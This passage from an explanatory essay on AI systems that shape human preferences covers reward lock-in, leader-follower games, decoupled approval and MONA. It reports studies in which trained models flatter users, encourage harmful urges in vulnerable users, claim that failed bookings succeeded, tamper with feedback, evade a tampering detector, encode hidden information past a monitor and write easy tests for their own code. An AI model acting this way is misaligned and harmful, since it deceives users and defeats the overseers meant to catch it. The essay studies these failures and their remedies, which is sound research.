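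But suppose Bob is already a believer when the developer fits the reward model. The AI then earns 100 whenever it shows him theories, even if he has since stopped believing and would score them at −100, so it draws him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Refitting the model periodically may not help, because if the AI has kept Bob a believer, he will ask for more theories. Similarly, if a therapy chatbot learns its reward model from a man who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought, it will go on encouraging them after he would have begun to question them.

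Judging outcomes by a person's initial preferences can also lead an AI to change that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. If his AI assistant pushes him into becoming one, he will dislike the life and score it at −10 per step. An AI that scores everything by his original ambition will push him anyway and keep pushing.

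### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows the policy each objective produces for Derek, and for Bob when he starts in his natural state with more than two steps left. Where several policies tie, the table lists the one Carroll and colleagues consider least desirable.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
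| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| Natural shifts | The person as he would have been at each step without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, with influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
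| Privileged reward | One version of him that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every version of him, none of whom may do worse than under inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

The final-reward objective is the most permissive towards influence. Even with a single step, the AI turns Bob into a believer, because the score depends on his preferences after the change. Carroll and colleagues compare this to ordinary training on human feedback, where people judge an answer after reading it and the answer can affect their judgment.

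The natural shifts approach resembles the uninfluenceable method that uses the feedback a person would have given under a safe policy. It avoids lock-in because people's tastes can still develop as they would have without the AI, but the AI doesn't try to help them improve on that development.

Only two objectives lead the AI to leave both men alone, and both are very cautious. The first forbids influence, which makes inaction the only recommended behaviour in most of the paper's examples. The second, ParetoUD, allows influence only if every version of the person accepts it, but when a person's preferences change, the earlier and later versions rarely agree that closely.

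This caution can also prevent helpful influence. Suppose Diana is slumped on the couch, scrolling through her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once energised, she scores it at 100 and wishes the trainer would always nudge her. The numbers and transitions are the same as Bob's, so any objective that depends only on these will treat the two cases alike. If it stops the AI from influencing Bob, it also stops the trainer from nudging Diana. Most people would probably want different answers in the two cases because of what each change consists of, which the model leaves out.

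A defender of real-time reward could reply that if the scores are right, converting Bob is best, since he gains far more than he loses. This reply assumes that we can add up a person's scores over time and that a score of 100 from the believer means as much as 100 from the sceptic. Philosophers dispute both assumptions, and no current method of learning rewards establishes the second.

### A follower without a strategy

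In the games of the earlier sections, the human chose her response, but here Bob makes no choice because the transition function $T$ determines how he changes. The AI accounts for this when it plans, as a self-driving car accounts for the physics of braking. The two-level problem of the AI-led formulation therefore reduces to one level.

The influence term survives this. Take two steps with actions $a_0$ and $a_1$, treat them as numbers, and let $\theta_1=f(\theta_0,a_0)$. Then the real-time total changes with the first action at the rate

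$$\frac{\partial R_{\theta_0}(a_0)}{\partial a_0}\;+\;\frac{\partial R_{\theta_1}(a_1)}{\partial\theta_1}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_0}.$$

The last product is what the AI gains at the second step from changing the person at the first. When the AI and the human shared a payoff, the corresponding term vanished because the human had already chosen what was best for both. Here the term need not vanish, even though Bob's AI shares his payoff in the sense that it receives exactly his scores, because nobody chooses $\theta_1$ to maximise anything.

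The AI has the same incentive whether we call this model human-led, because the way Bob changes is fixed before the AI plans, or AI-led, because the AI optimises against his predicted reaction.

Bob might strategically exaggerate his preferences. Over twelve steps, converting him earns 1,000 and doing nothing earns 120. If the sceptical Bob reported −1,000 for the first batch of theories instead of −100, the total from converting him would fall to 100, so the AI would leave him alone. But the believing Bob could report 200 a step instead of 100, raising the total to 1,200. Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest between the two Bobs never settles.

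### What models learn from thumbs up

For evidence from language models, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In each round the model held conversations, other language models played the users and rated its replies, and training then reinforced the conversations with especially good ratings and discouraged those with especially bad ones. There were four settings:

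- **Therapy:** a user describes a harmful urge, such as returning to drugs, and tends to approve if the model supports it.
- **Booking:** the model tries to book a ticket, the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the failure.
- **Advice:** a user wonders whether to try something harmful. If she does, she enjoys it and rates the rest of the conversation more highly.
- **Politics:** a user asks a question that reveals her views.

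The model had already been safety-trained, and at first it behaved almost entirely well, apart from some bad advice. Within a few rounds, harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings, and it grew more extreme as training went on. The model encouraged drug use, agreed with extreme political views and left out the drawbacks of risky choices. In the booking setting, it told users that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

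In the therapy and politics settings, the model gives a single reply, and the simulated user's way of rating never changes. The model therefore learns what that way of rating rewards, as a follower does with a badly written commitment, and doesn't influence the user's preferences. The advice setting comes closest to Bob's case, because the model can change what the user does and so how she rates it later, but Williams and colleagues themselves call that setting unrealistic.

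They also made only some of the therapy users easy to exploit, and gave these users backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else sound advice. The objective rewards this behaviour because a model that encouraged everybody would lose ratings from the other 98 percent, and one that encouraged nobody would miss the extra approval from the 2 percent.

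Common safeguards worked unevenly. Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety data, up to three-quarters of the training set, but this reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model learned to discourage users from booking rather than lie to them, which is harder to spot. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and showed none for the model that targeted the 2 percent.

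Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows how exploitable ratings affect training, but not how many real people give such ratings. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from 3,996 Americans. Each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief. Participants whose model argued for the theory also rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those whose model argued against it.

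A developer who trained on such ratings would therefore reward the model for promoting conspiracies, much as Bob the believer does. Unlike in Bob's case, a later correction could undo the change, and instructing the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting the theories. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

### How far people move

In Bob's example, a single step converts him. Real people are harder to persuade, though how much harder depends on the circumstances. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional canvassers and others across 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts picked their issues and prepared in advance, and were nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising real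 donations to a charity. The advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly, since after coaching, the experts could tie with an AI restricted to human speed and message length.

People in such studies have agreed to a conversation in which someone argues with them. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that persuasion this strong has not turned up outside studies, although any campaign or intelligence agency could use the technology.

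A field experiment published shortly afterwards supports that view. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (about 1 percentage point), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 (about 21 points).

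This is good evidence that a chatbot can't easily shift political views by slipping arguments into everyday use. It is weaker evidence about assistants trained on ratings, because the covert chatbot argued against its users, while training on ratings would more often teach an assistant to agree with them. An average shift of 1 point would also result if 2 percent of people moved by 50 points and nobody else moved, and Williams and colleagues' model could single out a vulnerable minority that small.

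Weak persuasion also changes how long the AI has to plan ahead before influence pays. Suppose each batch of theories converts Bob only with probability $p$. A failed attempt costs the AI 110 compared with doing nothing, and a successful one also earns it an extra 90 at every remaining step. With $n$ steps left, trying pays if

$$90\,p\,(n-1)>110.$$

With $p=1$ this gives the three steps found earlier. With $p=0.1$ the AI needs 14 steps, and with $p=0.01$ it needs 124. So people's resistance to persuasion protects them well from an AI that optimises over one conversation, but less well from one that optimises over a year of daily use.

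### Shorter horizons

Developers can use this by limiting the horizon over which the AI is trained to maximise reward. If its objective covers at most two steps, the AI leaves the sceptical Bob alone. A short horizon rules out influence that takes longer than the horizon to carry out, and it removes the incentive for influence that raises reward only after the horizon ends. Carroll and colleagues prove a partial converse for a simple class of cases, in which a person has two possible cognitive states and can't return from the second to the first. If the average reward per step is higher in the second state than it could be in the first, a sufficiently long horizon always creates an influence incentive under real-time reward, however much the change lowers reward at first.

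A short planning horizon doesn't stop an AI from influencing people in ways that bring immediate reward, and it can leave the later losses out of the AI's calculation. Suppose clickbait gets 6 clicks a day from a user who trusts her feed, while news gets 4. Once clickbait has disappointed her, news gets 2 and clickbait 1. A recommender that counts only today's clicks shows clickbait, and afterwards gets 2 clicks a day instead of 4. One that counts clicks over two days plans news today and clickbait tomorrow, for a total of 10. If it makes a new two-day plan every morning, it keeps postponing the clickbait and never shows it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to account for such later losses.

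The harmful behaviour that Williams and colleagues found needed only one or two turns. They also tried horizons of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the harm didn't grow significantly, so we can't tell from their results whether long horizons are worse in practice.

A short horizon also removes the AI's incentive to give help whose benefits come later. An AI tutor that sets a hard exercise may get a worse rating today but better ones for the next ten lessons. If training counts only today's rating, the tutor learns to give away the answer.

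### Rating actions the AI did not take

A different approach keeps the feedback but separates it from the action that may have distorted it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes *decoupled approval*, in which the AI draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one, $a$, and asks its supervisor about the other, $k$. Training then uses her answer to make $k$ more or less likely, and $a$ gets no credit for it. She is supposed to judge the long-run effects of $k$ herself, so training optimizes only her immediate approval.

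Suppose an assistant gives plain answers half the time and flatters the user the other half. Her honest approval is 1 for a plain answer and 0 for flattery, but flattery puts her in a good mood that adds 5 to the next score she gives. In ordinary training, flattery scores 5 and plain answers score 1, so the assistant learns to flatter. With decoupled approval, her mood still depends on what the assistant did, but not on which kind of answer it asks her to score. Her score averages 3.5 when it asks about a plain answer and 2.5 when it asks about flattery, so plain answers score 1 point higher, as they do in her honest approval.

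The general argument takes one line. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be her honest approval and $c$ the distortion. The expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big],$$

and the last factor is always zero. The step that splits the expectation works because $c$ depends on $a$, which the AI drew independently of $k$.

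Uesato and colleagues tested the method on an apple-collecting task in *REALab*, a simulated 3D world. REALab stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, so an AI can falsify the feedback by pushing a block.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
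| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the AI can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval figures are for the version based on policy gradients. Most of the improvement came from replacing long-run reward with one-step approval, and decoupling then lowered the rate to the 6 percent that occurred even when the AI had nothing to gain. The AI evaded the detector by learning to move both blocks in steps too small to trigger it. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would supervise.

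The proof holds only if the distortion affects all questions equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong an assumption for many real settings, because some actions raise the score specifically for questions about themselves. Suppose flattery adds 5 to the score only when the assistant asks about flattery. If it flatters with probability $q$, questions about flattery average $5q$ and questions about plain answers average 1. Training still favours plain answers if $q$ is below one-fifth, but above that it favours flattery, which raises $q$ further. Bob's case is of this kind, because seeing the theories makes him approve of seeing more of them. Decoupled approval therefore works least well when the AI changes the preference itself.

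It also asks a lot of the supervisor, who has to judge actions whose results she never sees.

### Approval in place of foresight

*Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, or MONA, tries to keep some of the long-term planning that short horizons throw away. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an AI to choose each action by

$$\max_a\; r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The AI never gets credit for later rewards themselves. The tutor can still learn to set hard exercises if the overseer expects them to pay off.

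Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to show that the AI then has a control incentive on the current state, reward and approval, but not on later ones. Ordinary training gives it a control incentive on the later ones too.

In one experiment, a language model summarised loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on each loan from its own summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the summary's tone by describing identical finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the stated nationality didn't affect the model's decisions. In a second experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the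 program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but higher on thorough ones that it hadn't seen.

The method depends on the overseer basing approval on a forecast rather than on the observed outcome. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a frozen copy of a model made the loan decision, the trained model learned to sway the copy through the tone of its summaries. The same could happen with a human overseer who finishes the task and then approves the first step according to the result. The AI would gain by nudging her, which would bring back the influence term.

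MONA also doesn't prevent the AI from influencing people within a single step. An assistant can still gain by flattering the person approving its answer, and Farquhar and colleagues say the method cannot cure sycophancy. Its drawback is that the AI won't learn good plans that the overseer fails to recognise. Their example is a move that experts at first took for a blunder, played by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Partly because of this drawback, they advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for much more capable ones.

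If Bob is the overseer, an AI trained with MONA doesn't show him the theories while he is a sceptic, because he disapproves of them, but it does show them to him if a friend converts him and he comes to approve. MONA removes the AI's gain from converting Bob, but the developer still has to decide whether to use his approval as a sceptic or as a convert.

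## Who leads in practice: speed, learning and experiments with people

In most of the models so far, the modeller decided who commits first. But when a company keeps updating a product while people keep adjusting to it, perhaps nobody has decided this. Who leads can then depend on how quickly each side adapts and what it learns from.

### The slower side can lead

Zrnic and colleagues study a company that deploys a predictive model and people who change their data to get better predictions from it. One of their examples is a spam filter. If the company replaces its filter once a year and spammers rewrite their emails every week, the spammers have time to learn what gets through and settle on their best response, so the company leads. If the company instead retrains the filter every few hours, the filter soon adjusts to any new kind of email. The spammers then do best by choosing the emails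 that will work best after the filter has adjusted, so the spammers lead.

Ride-sharing drivers have led in this way. Some occasionally log off together, the pricing algorithm reacts to the apparent shortage by raising fares, and the drivers log back on.

In Zrnic and colleagues' model, the slower side changes its choice once per round, and the faster side then changes its own many times before the next round. Neither side knows the other's payoffs, so both have to learn from experience.

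If the company is slower, it can try a slightly altered model in each round, wait for people to adapt, and adjust the model based on the resulting loss. Zrnic and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds, the company's average loss exceeds its loss in the company-led equilibrium by at most a constant times $\sqrt d/T^{1/4}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters in the model. They assume that people are no-regret learners with enough time to adapt in each round, and that the company's loss after they have adapted is a convex function of its model. Halving the bound takes sixteen times as many rounds.

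If the company is faster, it can finish fitting its model to people's current data before they change that data again. Both sides' average losses then approach their losses in the equilibrium where people lead. This result again assumes that people are no-regret learners, but here they must do nearly as well as the best fixed choice would have done *after the model had reacted to it*.

The slower side leads only if it compares its options by their value after the other side has adapted. In the driving study by Sagheb and colleagues, the planner never changed, but the car lost influence over repeated encounters because the planner didn't account for what drivers were learning. A developer who retrains an assistant once a year also doesn't lead if they treat the current ratings as fixed.

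### When both sides prefer the same leader

In one of Zrnic and colleagues' examples, a company and the people it makes predictions about both prefer the people to lead. The company predicts an outcome $y$ from a feature $x$, using the prediction $\theta x$. Before people change it, the feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the outcome equals the feature plus noise. People want high predictions, and they can all raise their feature by an amount $\mu$, up to 2, without changing the outcome.

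People gain $\mu\theta$ from this. The company's loss, beyond what the noise makes unavoidable, is

$$\tfrac12\big[(1-\theta)^2+\mu^2\theta^2\big],$$

so its best response is $\theta=1/(1+\mu^2)$. The more people inflate the feature, the less weight the company gives it.

| Who leads | Inflation $\mu$ | Weight $\theta$ | People's gain | Company's extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 2 | 1/5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
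| People | 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When the company leads, people inflate as much as they can whatever positive weight it chooses, so the company can only protect itself by choosing a low weight. When people lead, they take into account that more inflation will make the company trust the feature less, and they stop at 1. (The example needs a model with no constant term. If the company could add one, it would simply subtract the inflation.)

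Zrnic and colleagues' logistic regression case is similar, but the outcome is yes or no, and only people whose true outcome is no can change their features. In simulations, the advantage of letting people lead was larger when they could change their features more and when fewer people had a true outcome of yes. The two equilibria coincided when people could change their features only a little or when nearly everyone's true outcome was yes.

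The model makes the strong assumption that the whole population acts as a single player. In the regression example, if everyone else inflates by only 1, the weight is 1/2, and one person who inflates by 2 gains 1 instead of 0.5. Her own data barely affect the weight, so she has no reason to stop at 1. The drivers who logged off had to coordinate, but the millions of users who rate a chatbot usually don't, so they may not lead in the way this model describes, even if they change their habits slowly.

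The two sides can also disagree about who should lead. In the flattery example, each side does better by leading. Zrnic and colleagues point out that if both sides want to lead and can choose their speed, each has a reason to update more slowly than the other. In the extreme, this could stop them from interacting at all. Online platforms have an advantage here because they can monitor how fast their users adapt and set their own speed accordingly.

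When both sides adapt at similar speeds, there may be no clear leader. *Deep mechanism design* (2025), a paper on using machine learning to design social and economic rules, warns that the rules will then always suit people's past behaviour and that learning may become unstable. It compares this to two pedestrians who collide because they keep stepping to the same side. One remedy is to deliberately make the designer the leader by training the rules slowly, in an outer loop, against simulated people who adapt quickly in an inner loop.

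### A person, a machine and a bar on a screen

Chasnov and colleagues tested how the way a machine adapts affects what people do. They first reported the work in a 2023 preprint and published it in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025. They ran three main experiments, each with 20 people recruited online.

A participant moved a cursor left or right to choose a number $h$ between −1 and 1, while a machine chose a number $m$ that she couldn't see. A bar on her screen showed her current cost, and her only instruction was to keep the bar as small as possible. The costs were

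$$c_H=\tfrac12h^2+\tfrac{7}{30}m^2-\tfrac13hm+\tfrac{2}{15}h-\tfrac{22}{75}m+\tfrac{12}{125},\qquad c_M=\tfrac12m^2+h^2-hm.$$

Her cost is lowest at $h=0.1$ and $m=0.7$, and the machine's is lowest at $h=m=0$. If $m$ stays fixed, her best response is $h=m/3-2/15$. The machine's best response is to copy her, $m=h$.

In the first experiment, the machine moved part of the way towards its best response 60 times a second:

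$$m_{\text{next}}=(1-\alpha)\,m+\alpha h.$$

Chasnov and colleagues tested seven values of $\alpha$, from 0 to 1, each in two 40-second trials per person. The machine stays at −0.2, its Nash equilibrium action, when $\alpha=0$. It takes about four seconds to close half the gap between $m$ and $h$ when $\alpha=0.003$, and about a tenth of a second when $\alpha=0.1$. When $\alpha=1$, it matches $h$ immediately.

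The machine's speed determines what the bar shows her as she tries different positions. If the machine hardly moves, the bar shows how her cost depends on $h$ with $m$ fixed, and she ends up at her best response to the current $m$. If the machine keeps up with her, the bar shows only her costs when $m=h$, which are lowest at $h=0.2$. This is the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, and she can find it without knowing that she is leading or even that another player exists.

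People's choices followed this pattern, with their median positions shifting from the Nash equilibrium to the human-led one as the machine's speed rose. Positions did not differ significantly from the Nash prediction when the machine was fixed ($P=0.20$), or from the human-led prediction when it was fastest ($P=0.49$). These results don't prove that either prediction is exactly right, but in both cases positions were far from the other equilibrium ($t=-26.9$ and $t=21.2$).

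The slow machine did not become the leader because its updates always moved it towards the best response to her current position and ignored how she would react. The outcome therefore only seems to conflict with Zrnic and colleagues' result. If the machine had led with a fixed number, it would have chosen $m=-0.08$. Her best response would then have been −0.16, and the machine's cost would have been 0.016 instead of the 0.020 it gets in the Nash equilibrium.

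Chasnov and colleagues note that changing the machine's speed would not have changed where play could settle if people had also followed the gradient of their cost with $m$ held fixed. People got the leader's result because they judged positions by the costs they saw after the machine had moved.

### A machine that models her, and one that tunes its own rule

In the other two experiments, the machine reacted to her at once using the rule $m=Lh$, and changed the slope $L$ between trials. Both experiments began with $L=1$, so the machine copied her action at first.

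In the second experiment, the machine estimated how the person would react to it. It ran trials in pairs, added a small constant to its rule in one trial of each pair, and compared the results. If her median position moved from $h$ to $h'$ and its own from $m$ to $m'$, it estimated the slope of her reaction and then chose the best rule given that slope:

$$L_H=\frac{h'-h}{m'-m},\qquad L_{\text{next}}=\frac{1-2L_H}{1-L_H}.$$

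In theory, the copying rule gives $L_H=-0.2$, so the machine models the human as lowering $h$ when it raises $m$. Under that model, raising $m$ slightly from the human-led equilibrium would reduce the machine's cost, so the machine raises the slope of its rule to 7/6.

But the machine accounted only for how she reacts to its number, and she also reacts to its rule. She prefers a high $m$, and the new, steeper rule gives her more of it for each unit of $h$. Her best choice therefore rises from 0.20 to about 0.24, and the machine's cost rises from 0.020 to about 0.031.

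The theory predicts that this process, if continued, will settle at a *consistent conjectural variations equilibrium*, where each player is right about how the other reacts and reacts optimally given that knowledge. After ten updates, participants' positions had moved towards this equilibrium but still differed significantly from it ($P=0.02$). The slopes of their reactions did not differ significantly from the equilibrium slopes ($P=0.31$). The person gained and the machine lost, so the machine would have done better to keep copying her.

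In the third experiment, the machine tried two slightly different slopes in each pair of trials, compared its own costs, and moved the slope in the direction that lowered them. It didn't estimate the participant's reaction to the rule. She adapted to the rule during each trial, so the costs it compared already included her reaction.

For a slope $L$, her best response is

$$r(L)=\frac{22L-10}{35L^2-50L+75},$$

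which is zero at $L=5/11$. The machine's number is then zero too, which is exactly the outcome that minimises its cost. This is a *reverse Stackelberg equilibrium*, the result of the leader's best rule commitment.

She stays at zero because the two effects of moving on her cost cancel. Moving slightly to the right raises her cost directly at a rate of 2/15, but the machine responds by raising $m$ by 5/11 as much, which lowers her cost at a rate of $5/11\times22/75$, also 2/15. If $m$ were fixed at zero, she would move to −2/15.

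The table compares the predictions for all three experiments, together with an action commitment by the machine, which Chasnov and colleagues did not test.

| What the machine does | $h$ | $m$ | Her cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at its Nash action | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Copies her at once | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Best responds to its estimate of her reaction | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
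| Tunes its own rule | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Leads with a fixed number (not tested) | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.108 | 0.016 |

Participants in the third experiment started near the human-led equilibrium and ended near the machine's optimum. This shift left the machine better off and the participants worse off, although in theory their final cost is still well below their cost in the Nash equilibrium. The machine also gains much more by leading with a rule than with a number.

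The evidence that people reached the exact optimum is a little weaker than the preprint suggests. It reports no significant difference between their final positions and zero ($t=2.1$, $P=0.07$), but with the reported 19 degrees of freedom, that $t$ gives a $P$ of about 0.05. The slope of the final rule also differed significantly from 5/11 ($P=0.01$). The general result still seems solid, because Chasnov and colleagues found the same movement when they started from a different rule, gave the machine other optima, or replaced the quadratic costs.

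During a trial in the third experiment, the machine responded to the person instantly, so it followed her in its actions. It changed its rule only after she had had time to settle, so it led her through its choice of rule.

Chatbots retrained on user ratings may combine two speeds in the same way. This is an inference, since none of these experiments involved a chatbot. A chatbot adapts to a user's messages within seconds, while the developer may change the underlying model only every few months. The developer may pick versions through months-long tests on real users, which can select for steering, as described earlier. If so, the developer's search resembles the machine's search for a better slope.

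### How much the display matters

In these experiments, each person controlled one number and saw her exact cost immediately. Chatbot users have no such display. Someone who asks for advice may not learn for months whether it was good, and how she feels about an answer may be a poor guide to its effect on her. The experiments therefore show that people can find their best response when they see their costs immediately, but not what people do when that feedback is delayed or hidden. The experiments also lasted less than 15 minutes, and participants received a fixed two dollars.

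*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extended the first experiment to games in which the person, the AI or both controlled two numbers. Thirty people played each version. In the game where both sides controlled two numbers, the Nash prediction for the person was −0.25 on each and the human-led prediction was 0.25 on each. A faster AI again shifted play from the Nash prediction towards the human-led one. The person's cost fell as the AI got faster, while the AI's cost stayed about the same.

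Another 30 people played this game with a grid of shaded dots showing what their cost would be at nearby positions, instead of a circle whose size showed only their current cost. The new display shifted play back towards the Nash equilibrium.

The likely reason is that the grid showed costs with the AI's current action held fixed. It showed people where to move if the AI stayed where it was, which is how a player in the Nash equilibrium reasons. So accurate information about the present seems to have made them worse leaders. Showing people what their cost would be after the AI responded might have had the opposite effect, but Isa and colleagues did not test this.

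The comparison is flawed, though, because the two versions ran at different speeds. The AI updated once per step, and the version with the circle ran at 60 steps a second while the one with the grid ran at 24. An AI with $\alpha=0.01$ would take about 1.1 seconds to close half the gap to its best response in the first version and 2.9 seconds in the second. A slower AI moves play towards the Nash equilibrium whatever the display, so the display may not explain the whole difference.

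A person who understood the game could also try to influence the machine. In the third Chasnov experiment, she could accept a larger bar for a while to make the machine's preferred rules appear to work badly. Chasnov and colleagues acknowledge that people might reduce the machine's advantage by also reasoning about rules, and that the machine could then reason one level higher, and so on. They saw no such escalation, but participants could not see the machine's actions, and nobody had told them its goal.

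### Letting her reactions show what she wants

A machine can also use reaction rules to serve the person. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, study a game in which both sides have the same cost,

$$c(h,m)=\tfrac12h^2+\tfrac12m^2,$$

but only the person can see it. The machine observes the numbers the two of them choose and has to find the pair that is best for her. Most earlier methods would estimate her cost function first, as inverse reinforcement learning does. This algorithm estimates only where the minimum is.

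If the machine holds $m$ fixed, her best choice is $h=0$ whatever $m$ is, so the machine learns nothing about which $m$ she would like. The algorithm therefore also runs a trial in which the machine's number moves with hers. Suppose its current estimate of the best pair is $h=0$ and $m=0.6$. The machine adopts the rule $m=h+0.6$, which lets her reduce $m$ by lowering $h$. Her best choice is $h=-0.3$, which gives $m=0.3$. She accepts a worse $h$ to get a better $m$, and the machine can infer from this which direction to move its estimate of $m$. The new estimate is 0.3, the next is 0.15, and so on.

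Each iteration has one trial with a fixed $m$, which updates the machine's estimate of the best $h$, and one with the moving rule, which updates its estimate of the best $m$. In the simplest version, 80 people played ten iterations, in groups of ten with different starting estimates. The machine's estimates quickly converged on the true minimum, as the simulations predicted. They also converged in three versions, each played by 20 people, in which one or both sides controlled two numbers.

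The machine in this experiment and the one in the third Chasnov experiment both commit to a rule, let the person respond and then revise the rule. One machine revises it to lower its own separate cost, while the other moves it towards where the person pulls. It is hard to tell which of the two a system is doing just from knowing that it adapts its reactions to a user.

Isa and colleagues say the main limitation is that they prescribed the cost function people should minimise, which let them check whether the machine had found it. With an exoskeleton, one application they have in mind, researchers could check the result against the measured energy a person uses in walking. For a chatbot there may be nothing comparable to measure. Like inverse reinforcement learning, the method also misses any cost that doesn't affect what people do.

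*Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (2026) takes the more usual approach of estimating the person's costs. In its first experiment, ten people performed a tracking task, switching between active and passive phases. The estimated weight they gave to their position rose to a plateau within about 15 seconds when they were active and dropped rapidly when they became passive. An explicit estimate like this can reveal that a person has stopped trying. The simpler algorithm lacks this check because it assumes that the person always best responds.

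### A follower who misleads the leader

The algorithm by Isa and colleagues is safe to use with a person who shares its goal, because that person has no reason to mislead it. When the goals differ, a follower who knows how the leader learns may choose actions partly to influence what the leader concludes from them. Güçlü and colleagues analyse this in the game described earlier, in which two players' efforts should add up to a target that only the follower knows.

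Suppose the target is 1 and the leader's estimate of it is $z$. With the same cost weights as before, she commits to contributing $\tfrac38z$ minus half of his contribution, and his best response for the current round is $0.4-0.15z$. If he contributes $\delta$ more than that, his cost in the round, apart from a constant due to noise, is

$$1.25\,\delta^2+0.1125\,\big(z-\tfrac83\big)^2.$$

The first term is what he loses now by deviating from his best response. The second term shrinks as her estimate rises towards 8/3, but his current $\delta$ can change only her later estimates.

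The leader can learn by working out what target each of his past contributions would imply if he had best responded, and averaging the results. An extra $\delta$ in every round then raises her estimate by $2.5\,\delta$. Once the estimate has settled, and leaving out the noise, the outcomes are:

| His extra contribution $\delta$ | Her estimate | Each contributes | His cost | Her cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
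| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 0.24 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The last row shows the best he can do with a constant distortion. He works harder to convince her that the target is high, and she responds by working harder too. Their total effort gets closer to the real target, which benefits him, but she puts more weight on avoiding effort and ends up worse off.

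A better way of estimating the target cannot remove the problem. Güçlü and colleagues prove this by considering two nearby targets. If the leader's method could tell them apart accurately, a follower with the lower target could act as though he had the higher one. She would then see the same data in both cases and adopt the higher estimate, which he prefers. A dishonest follower gains more from imitating one with a different target when she learns more accurately from honest followers. This is why her guaranteed loss grows with his budget for manipulation. The averaging method achieves the best possible growth rate, and she doesn't need to know his budget to use it.

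In the case where a little manipulation helps the leader, the true target is 1, but her crude method gives an average estimate of only 0.46. The follower wants her to believe the target is 3, so he pushes the estimate up, which at first brings it closer to the truth. With a very small manipulation budget, her loss per round falls by about 0.3 percent. With a budget about thirty times larger, her loss is about 6 percent higher than with no manipulation, because the distortion in his contributions now adds more to her loss than the better estimate reduces it. With a different weight in her cost function, even slight manipulation hurts her.

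In this game the leader does commit first, to how she will respond to the follower's contributions and how she will learn from them. But her second commitment is a rule for updating her estimate in response to what he does. He knows the rule and optimises against it, much as an AI that leads optimises against a person's predicted reaction.

A chatbot retrained on user ratings could be the follower, though this too is an inference. As in the earlier two-month example, the chatbot can gain reward by distorting what the developer learns if training credits early answers for scores under later reward models.
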